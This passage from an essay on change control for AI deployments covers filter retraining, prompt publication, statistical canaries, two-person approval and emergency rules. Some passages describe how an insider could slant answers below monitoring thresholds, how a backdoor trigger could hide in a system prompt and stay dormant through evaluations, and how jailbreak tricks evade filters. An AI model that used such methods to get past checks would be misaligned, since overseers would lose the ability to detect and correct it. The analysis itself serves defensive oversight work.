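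Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (7 August 2026) describes the change. Over several weeks, staff rewrote the rules that separate allowed questions from blocked ones and asked experts inside and outside the company for comments. They then produced new training data from the rules, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally caught dangerous requests. In Anthropic's tests, the number of biology questions sent to the weaker model fell by about 85%. The classifier still diverts questions on virology, toxicology and the design of molecules, so professional biologists cannot yet use Fable 5 for much of their work.

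Anthropic called this an improvement. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) called it a loosening in its headline, but also described it as "a rewrite, not a removal". The change is both an improvement and a loosening, because the new filter lets more through and, according to Anthropic, is better at telling a harmless question from a dangerous one. Unlike moving a threshold, retraining can produce a better classifier, which can let through the 19,990 harmless questions in the earlier example without letting through all ten dangerous ones.

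To tell how much of the change was improvement and how much was loosening, an outsider would need to know how many dangerous questions the old and new filters missed. Anthropic gave a figure only for the fall in blocked questions. It had a good reason not to publish the other figure, which might encourage people to test the filter. But its policy depends on whether the risk rose significantly, and outsiders have to take the company's word that it did not.

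Fable 5 kept its name and its own capabilities did not change, so Anthropic's policy did not require it to publish a new analysis of the model. Anthropic only had to report the change later if it was noteworthy, but it announced the change at once. Anthropic had retrained the small AI model in the filter, but nothing in the policy suggests that retraining a filter counts as deploying a model.

For some users, the effect was still much like a model release. A patient's question about a blood test would probably have gone to a weaker model in July and to Fable 5 in August.

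Anthropic has sold one model as two products because of a difference in safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with the safeguards lifted in some areas. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to everybody and Mythos 5 only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems and run infrastructure. Lifting the same safeguards from Fable 5 for all users would have given the public access to abilities that the company considered too dangerous for general release, without any change to the weights. Anthropic would surely have treated that as a major decision. But it differs from the August change only in degree, and the policy leaves Anthropic to judge where a change becomes significant.

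The model that answers blocked questions also changed that summer. In June, Fable 5 sent them to Claude Opus 4.8, and by August it sent them to Opus 5. This change to a routing rule meant that a user whose question set off the filter got an answer from a newer model. The update was an obvious one to make and may well have improved the answers, but it could also raise the risk slightly if the new fallback knew more biology than the old one. Anthropic said Opus 5 could not help a malicious user as much as Fable 5 could, but did not compare it with Opus 4.8.

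### What companies publish between releases

Companies publish some of these changes voluntarily. Anthropic began publishing the system prompts for its Claude apps in August 2024, and xAI has put Grok's prompts on GitHub since May 2025. Readers can compare two versions of a published prompt and see which sentence changed. This would be the best protection against the invented prompt change if the company published the new version promptly and used the same text in its product. The return of old instructions to Grok in July 2025 showed that the prompt in use can differ from the published one.

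Anthropic also keeps a public changelog, a dated list of product changes where readers can find entries about safeguards. *Updates to our Usage Policy and cyber safeguards for cryptanalysis*, dated 8 December 2026, is a useful example of such an entry. Anthropic had extended its filters to block research into new ways of breaking widely used encryption. The entry names the three models the change applies to and estimates that it will affect less than 0.006% of sessions on one of them, Opus 5.5. It also warns that the filter may block some legitimate work, such as number theory research, and explains how programmers can report mistakes.

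That entry concerns a stricter filter, which users would soon have noticed because it blocks requests. A company has less reason to announce a looser filter, unless customers have been complaining, as Fable 5's users had. The public record may therefore cover tightened filters more fully than loosened ones.

Some changes are almost impossible for users to detect, such as the limits on AI development work that Anthropic at first hid from users of Fable 5. One way Anthropic applied these limits was to modify the prompt, according to a system card passage quoted by Willison (2026). Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic. An affected user would have seen only a somewhat worse answer, with no error and no notice of a switch to another model. The episode is also evidence that an AI company can regard a prompt change as a safety measure important enough to document.

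The companies are much more open about changes to the policies themselves. Anthropic publishes recent versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy alongside a copy with every change marked. OpenAI promises to publish material changes to its governance framework, and its reasons for them, within 30 days. Outsiders can therefore track changes to the wording of a company's safety policy. They usually cannot track changes to a filter's threshold, the rules behind a classifier or the conditions under which a router picks one model over another, and companies do not normally reveal who approved such changes or what tests they passed.

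Outside reviewers fill only part of this gap. Anthropic's policy requires a full external review of a Risk Report when the report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version leaves out important information. A trust that helps oversee the company can also ask for a review. Roughly once a year, a third party checks whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether its decisions were good. If staff judged a filter change too minor to include in a Risk Report, a reviewer of that report might have no reason to ask about it.

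### Reviews that no policy mentions

AI companies may review changes to their prompts even if these policies do not mention it. In April 2026, Anthropic publicly promised to run evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, but the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in July does not mention them. Outsiders learned of xAI's review process for prompts when the company admitted that someone had bypassed it.

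Other companies, and other teams at the same companies, may have similar rules that they have never described. A company has good commercial reasons to test the prompts for a product with hundreds of millions of users, even if no law or policy requires it. Outsiders can only guess how often companies do this and how strict the tests are.

The documents do establish which reviews a company has promised. Anthropic supported SB 53, arguing that the law would prevent companies from quietly abandoning their safety commitments as competition increased. That protection covers only the commitments in a company's published framework. A company that tests every prompt change without having promised to can stop at any time without breaking the law or telling anyone.

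## How far the comparison holds and what controls it supports

CrowdStrike's failure supports new rules for AI companies only if prompts, classifier lists and routing rules resemble detection files in the ways that mattered in July 2024. The argument has three premises:

1. A change to one of these items can alter what a product does for all its users at once.
2. Because of how the company classes the change, it skips some of the checks required for new software or a new model.
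3. That class is a poor guide to how many people the change can reach or how much harm it can do.

If the premises are true, a company should decide how to check a change based on its reach and likely effect, not its file type.

### Prompts, classifier lists and routing rules

System prompts fit the first premise well, as OpenAI's overnight patch to ChatGPT showed. But a prompt is less powerful than a new model, because it mostly steers abilities the model already has.

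The second premise is only partly true of prompts, since Anthropic tested its length limit for Claude Code for weeks before releasing it. The third premise has better support. The limit made Claude worse at programming, even though a word limit looks like a matter of style. Anthropic said the limit had this effect "in combination with other prompt changes", so a reviewer who considered the new line by itself might not have predicted it.

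A classifier's threshold applies to every request, but moving it changes the outcome only for requests that score between the old and new values. In the earlier biology filter example, that was 20,000 questions in a million. Most users would notice nothing, but the affected questions might include some of the most dangerous ones. For filters, then, the severity of the possible harm matters more than the number of people affected.

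Nobody has shown that companies exempt classifier lists from checks. The filter changes they have described in public, such as Anthropic's new biology filter, went through more review than most software does. But Anthropic had retrained that classifier, and outsiders don't know whether an employee who moves a threshold from 30 to 60 has to go through a similar review.

Routing rules vary the most. GPT-5's router handled nearly every question in ChatGPT, while a rule that picks between two identical servers affects only speed. Anthropic's load-balancing change of August 2025 falls between these because it made answers worse for some users. If staff checked it only for capacity, it would closely resemble the CrowdStrike case, but Anthropic has not published which checks it ran.

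The conclusion is also hard to apply in practice, because a company doesn't know a change's effect until it has tested it. Cloudflare's engineers thought the switch behind their December 2025 outage was harmless. Reach is easier to establish beforehand, since a company can look up which products, models and users a file applies to. To estimate the effect roughly, it can run the same thousand requests through the old and new versions and count the answers that differ in substance. Because a model's answers vary anyway, it should also run the old version twice and see how often those answers differ. If a change has wide reach and its effect is still unknown, the company should treat it as serious.

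NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue from the American government's standards agency, calls for each organisation to "determine and document" which types of change need review and approval. A company could comply and still keep an exemption for content updates, but it would have to document the exemption, so colleagues and auditors could question it.

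### Faults that leave the service running

A worse prompt can be harder to notice than a crash, because the chatbot keeps answering while a crashed computer stops reporting at once. When Claude Code got worse in March 2026, Anthropic at first had trouble distinguishing complaints from normal variation in user feedback. Neither its tests nor its employees' use of the product initially reproduced the problems.

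A faulty prompt is easier to reverse than CrowdStrike's update was. An AI company's servers are still running and can load the old prompt within minutes, whereas CrowdStrike's customers had to repair many computers by hand. But a fault that nobody notices can last for weeks, and restoring the old prompt doesn't undo the effects of advice that people have already followed.

Small losses of quality are hard to measure. Suppose an assistant completes 80% of its programming tasks, and a new prompt reduces this to 77%. If the company tries each prompt on 100 tasks, luck alone will often make the two scores differ by six points, which is enough to hide the loss. The standard formula gives the number of tasks needed in each group:

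(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.77 × 0.23) ÷ (0.80 − 0.77)² ≈ 2,900

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when the two prompts are equally good. The 0.84 gives the company an 80% chance of detecting the loss if it is real, so even with 2,900 tasks in each group, the company would miss the loss one time in five. Small losses need far more tasks than large ones because the formula divides by the square of the difference.

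| Success falls from 80% to | Tasks needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 60% | About 80 |
| 77% | About 2,900 |
| 79% | About 25,600 |

A popular chatbot receives 2,900 requests very quickly, but somebody has to decide which answers were good. Unlike a programming test, a conversation about a family quarrel has no known result to check the answer against. If the company can reliably grade 200 live answers a day from each group, it needs more than two weeks to detect the three-point loss.

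Testing before release needs a smaller sample because the company can run both prompts on the same tasks. Suppose the new prompt fails on 6% of tasks that the old one completed, and completes 3% that the old one failed. The overall loss is again three points, but about 780 tasks are enough to detect it, since the other 91% have the same result under both prompts.

A canary detects large faults better than small ones. Spotify's *What is a Canary Release?* explains that the first group of users is too small for subtle comparisons but can reveal a fivefold rise in crashes, and that later stages, from about 10% of users, allow finer comparisons. Google advises that a service with varied requests needs more canary traffic than one with similar requests, and few services receive requests as varied as a chatbot's. A small canary should catch a prompt that makes the model refuse half of all questions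 or reply in the wrong language, but probably not one that makes it slightly worse at tax law.

Rare effects are even harder to detect. Suppose a change affects one request in 100,000 and the company inspects a random sample of 10,000. The chance that the sample contains at least one affected request is 1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^10,000, or about 9.5%. To raise that to 95%, the company would have to inspect about 300,000 requests. A product with 20 million requests a day would meanwhile give about 200 affected answers daily. An inspector who saw one might also mistake it for an ordinary bad answer.

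Targeted tests work much better if the company knows what to look for. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report on secret changes to AI systems, says that a consistent political bias is fairly easy to detect, because an evaluator can ask a model about sensitive topics repeatedly. It says that behavior is much harder to detect if it appears only after a particular trigger, because it can stay dormant throughout an evaluation. A prompt that slants every answer about rent control is fairly easy to detect, but only if somebody thinks to ask about rent control.

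### An insider who wants the effect

A staged rollout is designed to catch accidents. The engineer who wrote CrowdStrike's July rule did not want computers to crash and would have stopped the rollout at the first sign of trouble. But an employee who deliberately slants a chatbot's answers will pick wording that leaves the error rate, speed and average rating unchanged. If the slant applies to one candidate in one city, it may affect one request in 100,000. Each stage of the rollout will look healthy, so the change will reach everyone with the company's approval.

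Two-person approval addresses this problem directly if the deployment system enforces it. Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg*, last updated in May 2024, describes one way to do this in Borg, the system that runs Google's programs on its servers. Before Borg starts a program that can reach sensitive data, it normally checks that the code and the settings supplied with it have been reviewed, even if the employee requesting the deployment has permission to run the program.

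An AI company could do the same for a prompt. When a second person approves the text, the system calculates a fingerprint from it, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single letter. Each server recalculates the fingerprint before loading the prompt and rejects any text that doesn't match. The fingerprint has to cover the instructions the product actually sends, because xAI's code brought back old lines in July 2025. Many products also insert the date or a user's preferences, so the company would need to fingerprint the fixed text and separately review the code that fills in the rest.

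The control fails if changes can bypass it. Google's description covers settings supplied when a program starts, but the faulty quota policy of June 2025 went into a database that was already feeding running programs. If an AI company stores its prompts in a database so that staff can edit them quickly, an approval check on new programs will not cover them. Spradlin and colleagues recommend listing every way an administrator could make a change without review, and closing or guarding each one.

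Two-person approval also fails if the two people collude, or if an attacker takes over both accounts. NIST suggests rotating the task among people to reduce the risk of collusion. It also expects both people to have the skill to judge whether the change is correct. For a prompt, that probably means one of them should know how the model responds to instructions. Senior managers are a harder problem because, as Banerjee and Aarne point out, they can often override security controls and influence internal reviews. A reviewer who works for the person requesting the change may not feel free to refuse.

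Tamper-evident logs make it harder to hide a change after it is made. Each entry contains a fingerprint of the entry before it, so if somebody rewrites Tuesday's entry, the fingerprint stored in Wednesday's no longer matches. Banerjee and Aarne recommend recording who approved a deployment, what testing took place and how the model should behave. An investigator could then compare the stated purpose of a prompt change with what it did. But the log is useful only if somebody reads it, and it contains only changes made through the system that writes it. A person who controls the whole log could also rebuild it from Tuesday onwards, so it makes sense to keep a copy with an outside auditor.

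If a company publishes its prompts, outsiders can check them for slant, including slant that its managers wanted. But they can check only after a prompt is live, and the published text may differ from the instructions in use. Publishing classifier lists is less suitable because the exact terms and thresholds would help people evade the filter.

A published prompt may not reveal its purpose either. Banerjee and Aarne mention that an attacker could swap in a system prompt containing the password for a backdoor, which is hidden behavior trained into the model. The password could be an ordinary phrase, so reviewers and the public could read it without suspecting anything. Only tests of the model itself might reveal the backdoor.

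### Urgent changes to filters

The best objection to these controls is that some filters have to change within minutes. When somebody posts a new trick for getting dangerous answers out of a chatbot, thousands of people may copy it within the hour, so a week of evaluations would be far too slow. CrowdStrike made a similar, partly fair argument about new attacks. In guidance reproduced in myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization*, NIST tells organisations to consider the risk of requiring two approvals when public safety depends on an immediate response.

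The objection applies mainly to tightening a filter. A company seldom needs to loosen one within minutes, unless the filter has started to block something important, such as questions about first aid. In that case the company can usually roll back to the previous version, which has already passed review. Rollback also needs some care, because the older filter may lack protection against tricks discovered since.

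For the remaining cases, the company needs an emergency path. One person on call writes the new rule, and a second approves it after a few minutes' discussion. The system sends the rule to a small first group and stops the rollout automatically if the share of blocked requests jumps. If nothing goes wrong, everyone gets the rule minutes later. The rule expires after, say, 72 hours unless it has passed the normal evaluation. Someone who took no part in the decision reviews it on the next working day.

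If even the second approver is unavailable, the system could let one person act alone and alert others. Google permits this in emergencies, but the developer has to submit a justification. Google's system saves a copy of the code and notifies the central security team and the team responsible for the service. A daily check continues to flag programs deployed this way.

Starting with a small group delays protection for everyone else. Suppose people use the new trick 100 times a minute on a product that receives about 14,000 requests a minute, or 20 million a day. If the company applies the rule to 1% of traffic for ten minutes, about 990 attempts get through that an instant release would have stopped. But if the rule is faulty and blocks everything, it blocks about 1,400 requests before the system stops it, compared with about 140,000 if it had applied to all traffic for the same ten minutes.

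The company can do better by using a larger group for a shorter time. A group of 5% receives as many requests in two minutes as a group of 1% does in ten, so the test is about equally informative, but only 190 attempts get through instead of 990. The choice still depends on how much harm the trick can do. If it produces rude jokes, 990 extra attempts hardly matter. If it produced usable instructions for a weapon, the company might reasonably prefer to send the rule to everyone at once, even if that blocked 140,000 harmless requests.

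Automatic expiry is meant to keep hurried rules from becoming permanent, but if nobody finishes the evaluation by Sunday night, the filter will start letting the trick through again. The system should therefore warn staff well before the deadline. For the most dangerous subjects, it would be safer to require a named manager to decide whether to extend the rule or let it lapse. The company also has to pay people to be on call at night and to practise the procedure, as Cloudflare did in its drill.

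An emergency path attracts anyone who wants to avoid review, including an insider. Spradlin and colleagues recommend that every use raise an alarm and that somebody audit it quickly. They add that emergencies must be rare, because a suspicious use would be hard to spot among many ordinary ones. If a team uses the path every day, its normal procedure is probably too slow, and the company should fix it.

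### Approval by habit

If a second person must review every change, reviewers may approve changes without much thought. If a company makes 40 prompt and filter changes a day and a careful review takes 15 minutes, the reviews would take ten hours a day. A reviewer who has approved 200 harmless changes in a row will probably not read the next one closely. Spradlin and colleagues warn that review becomes "rubber-stamping" unless the reviewer understands each change or asks the author to explain it. Automated checks can have a similar problem. Google found that operators may ignore or switch off a canary that raises too many false alarms, and it recommends watching perhaps a dozen measurements at most.

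This is a good objection to giving every change the same human review, but it is weaker against automated tests, because a program runs the same checks on the two-hundredth change as on the first. A company could release a corrected spelling on a help page once it passes the tests, and save its reviewers for changes that reach many people or involve a dangerous subject. If four of the 40 daily changes fall into that group, a reviewer could spend half an hour on each and finish in two hours.

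The sorting then becomes the weak point. An author in a hurry will be tempted to call a change minor, much as CrowdStrike called its rules "content". The system should therefore determine a change's reach from the products and users the file applies to, not from a box the author ticks. A reviewer should also check a small random sample of the minor changes each week. Small edits can add up to a large one, so the company also needs to test the whole prompt from time to time.

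A company could also test whether its reviewers are paying attention by planting bad prompt changes, with a block that prevents them from going live. Banerjee and Aarne suggest testing filters for training data in a similar way, by planting bad samples that the filters should catch. If reviewers approved eight of 20 planted changes, the company would know not to rely heavily on their approval. Employees might resent the tests, and reviewers might learn to recognise the planted changes. Google exempts some code from human review before deployment, notably machine learning code that developers revise repeatedly, and uses other controls in those cases.

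Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that many of the security measures they recommend reduce productivity, which keeps companies from adopting them. A company with three employees and a few hundred customers could reasonably manage with a version history, a short automated test and a quick way to roll back changes.

### One prompt change from proposal to full release

In an invented example, a company's assistant receives 20 million requests a day, and users complain that it ends every answer with unwanted suggestions. On Monday an employee proposes adding the line "Stop when you have answered the question." to the system prompt. The employee saves the change in the version history with a note stating its purpose, which measurements would count as failure, and which version to restore if it fails. The system detects that the prompt reaches every user on two models, so the change has to go through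 the full procedure.

On Tuesday a program assembles the complete prompt as the product would send it and tests it on both models. Each model attempts the same 3,000 tasks with the old prompt and with the new one. On both models, the two prompts' results differ by 0.2 percentage points, with a margin of error of about one point. The company also runs tests on political questions, dangerous requests and health.

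The health test, which contains 200 questions from people who describe urgent symptoms, shows a problem. With the old prompt, the assistant told 190 of them to seek medical help, but with the new one only 162. The model had treated that advice as one more unwanted suggestion. The employee adds "but always include safety warnings", and the program repeats all the tests because the extra words could also have side effects. This time the assistant gives the advice in 189 cases.

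On Wednesday a reviewer from another team reads the new wording and 50 pairs of answers that differ between the old and new prompts. The reviewer asks why some cooking answers no longer mention allergies, and the employee finds that answers under the old prompt had also left them out in similar cases. The reviewer approves the text and the system stores its fingerprint. If the employee changed even a comma, the servers would reject the prompt until somebody approved it again. The company's own staff use the new prompt for the rest of the day.

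On Thursday the system gives the new prompt to 1% of users, while another 1% keep the old prompt and serve as the comparison. Google considers before-and-after comparisons risky, though comparing Thursday with Wednesday would be easier. A news story or a school holiday could change what people ask, and the company might mistake the effect for that of the prompt. The canary runs for 24 hours to include both busy and quiet periods, and no other prompt change runs at the same time. The system tracks errors, refusals, answer length, unexpected languages and complaints. Answers become 12% shorter, as intended, and the other measures change little.

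On Friday the group grows to 10% and stays there over the weekend. Another model grades 3,000 answers from each group, and staff check 300 of its grades. The new prompt scores half a point lower, which could easily be chance. A loss of more than about 2.6 points is unlikely, but a smaller one is possible. The company decides that shorter answers are worth that risk. It gives the new prompt to half its users on Monday and to the rest on Tuesday, eight days after the proposal.

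The company publishes the new text the same day. Each night a program compares the fingerprint on every server with the approved one, and the quality tests continue on the live service. If the new line had also harmed one request in 100,000, it would have harmed about two requests on Thursday and 20 a day over the weekend. The tests and the canary would almost certainly have missed it. Wednesday's reviewer would have had the best chance of stopping it before it harmed 200 requests a day.
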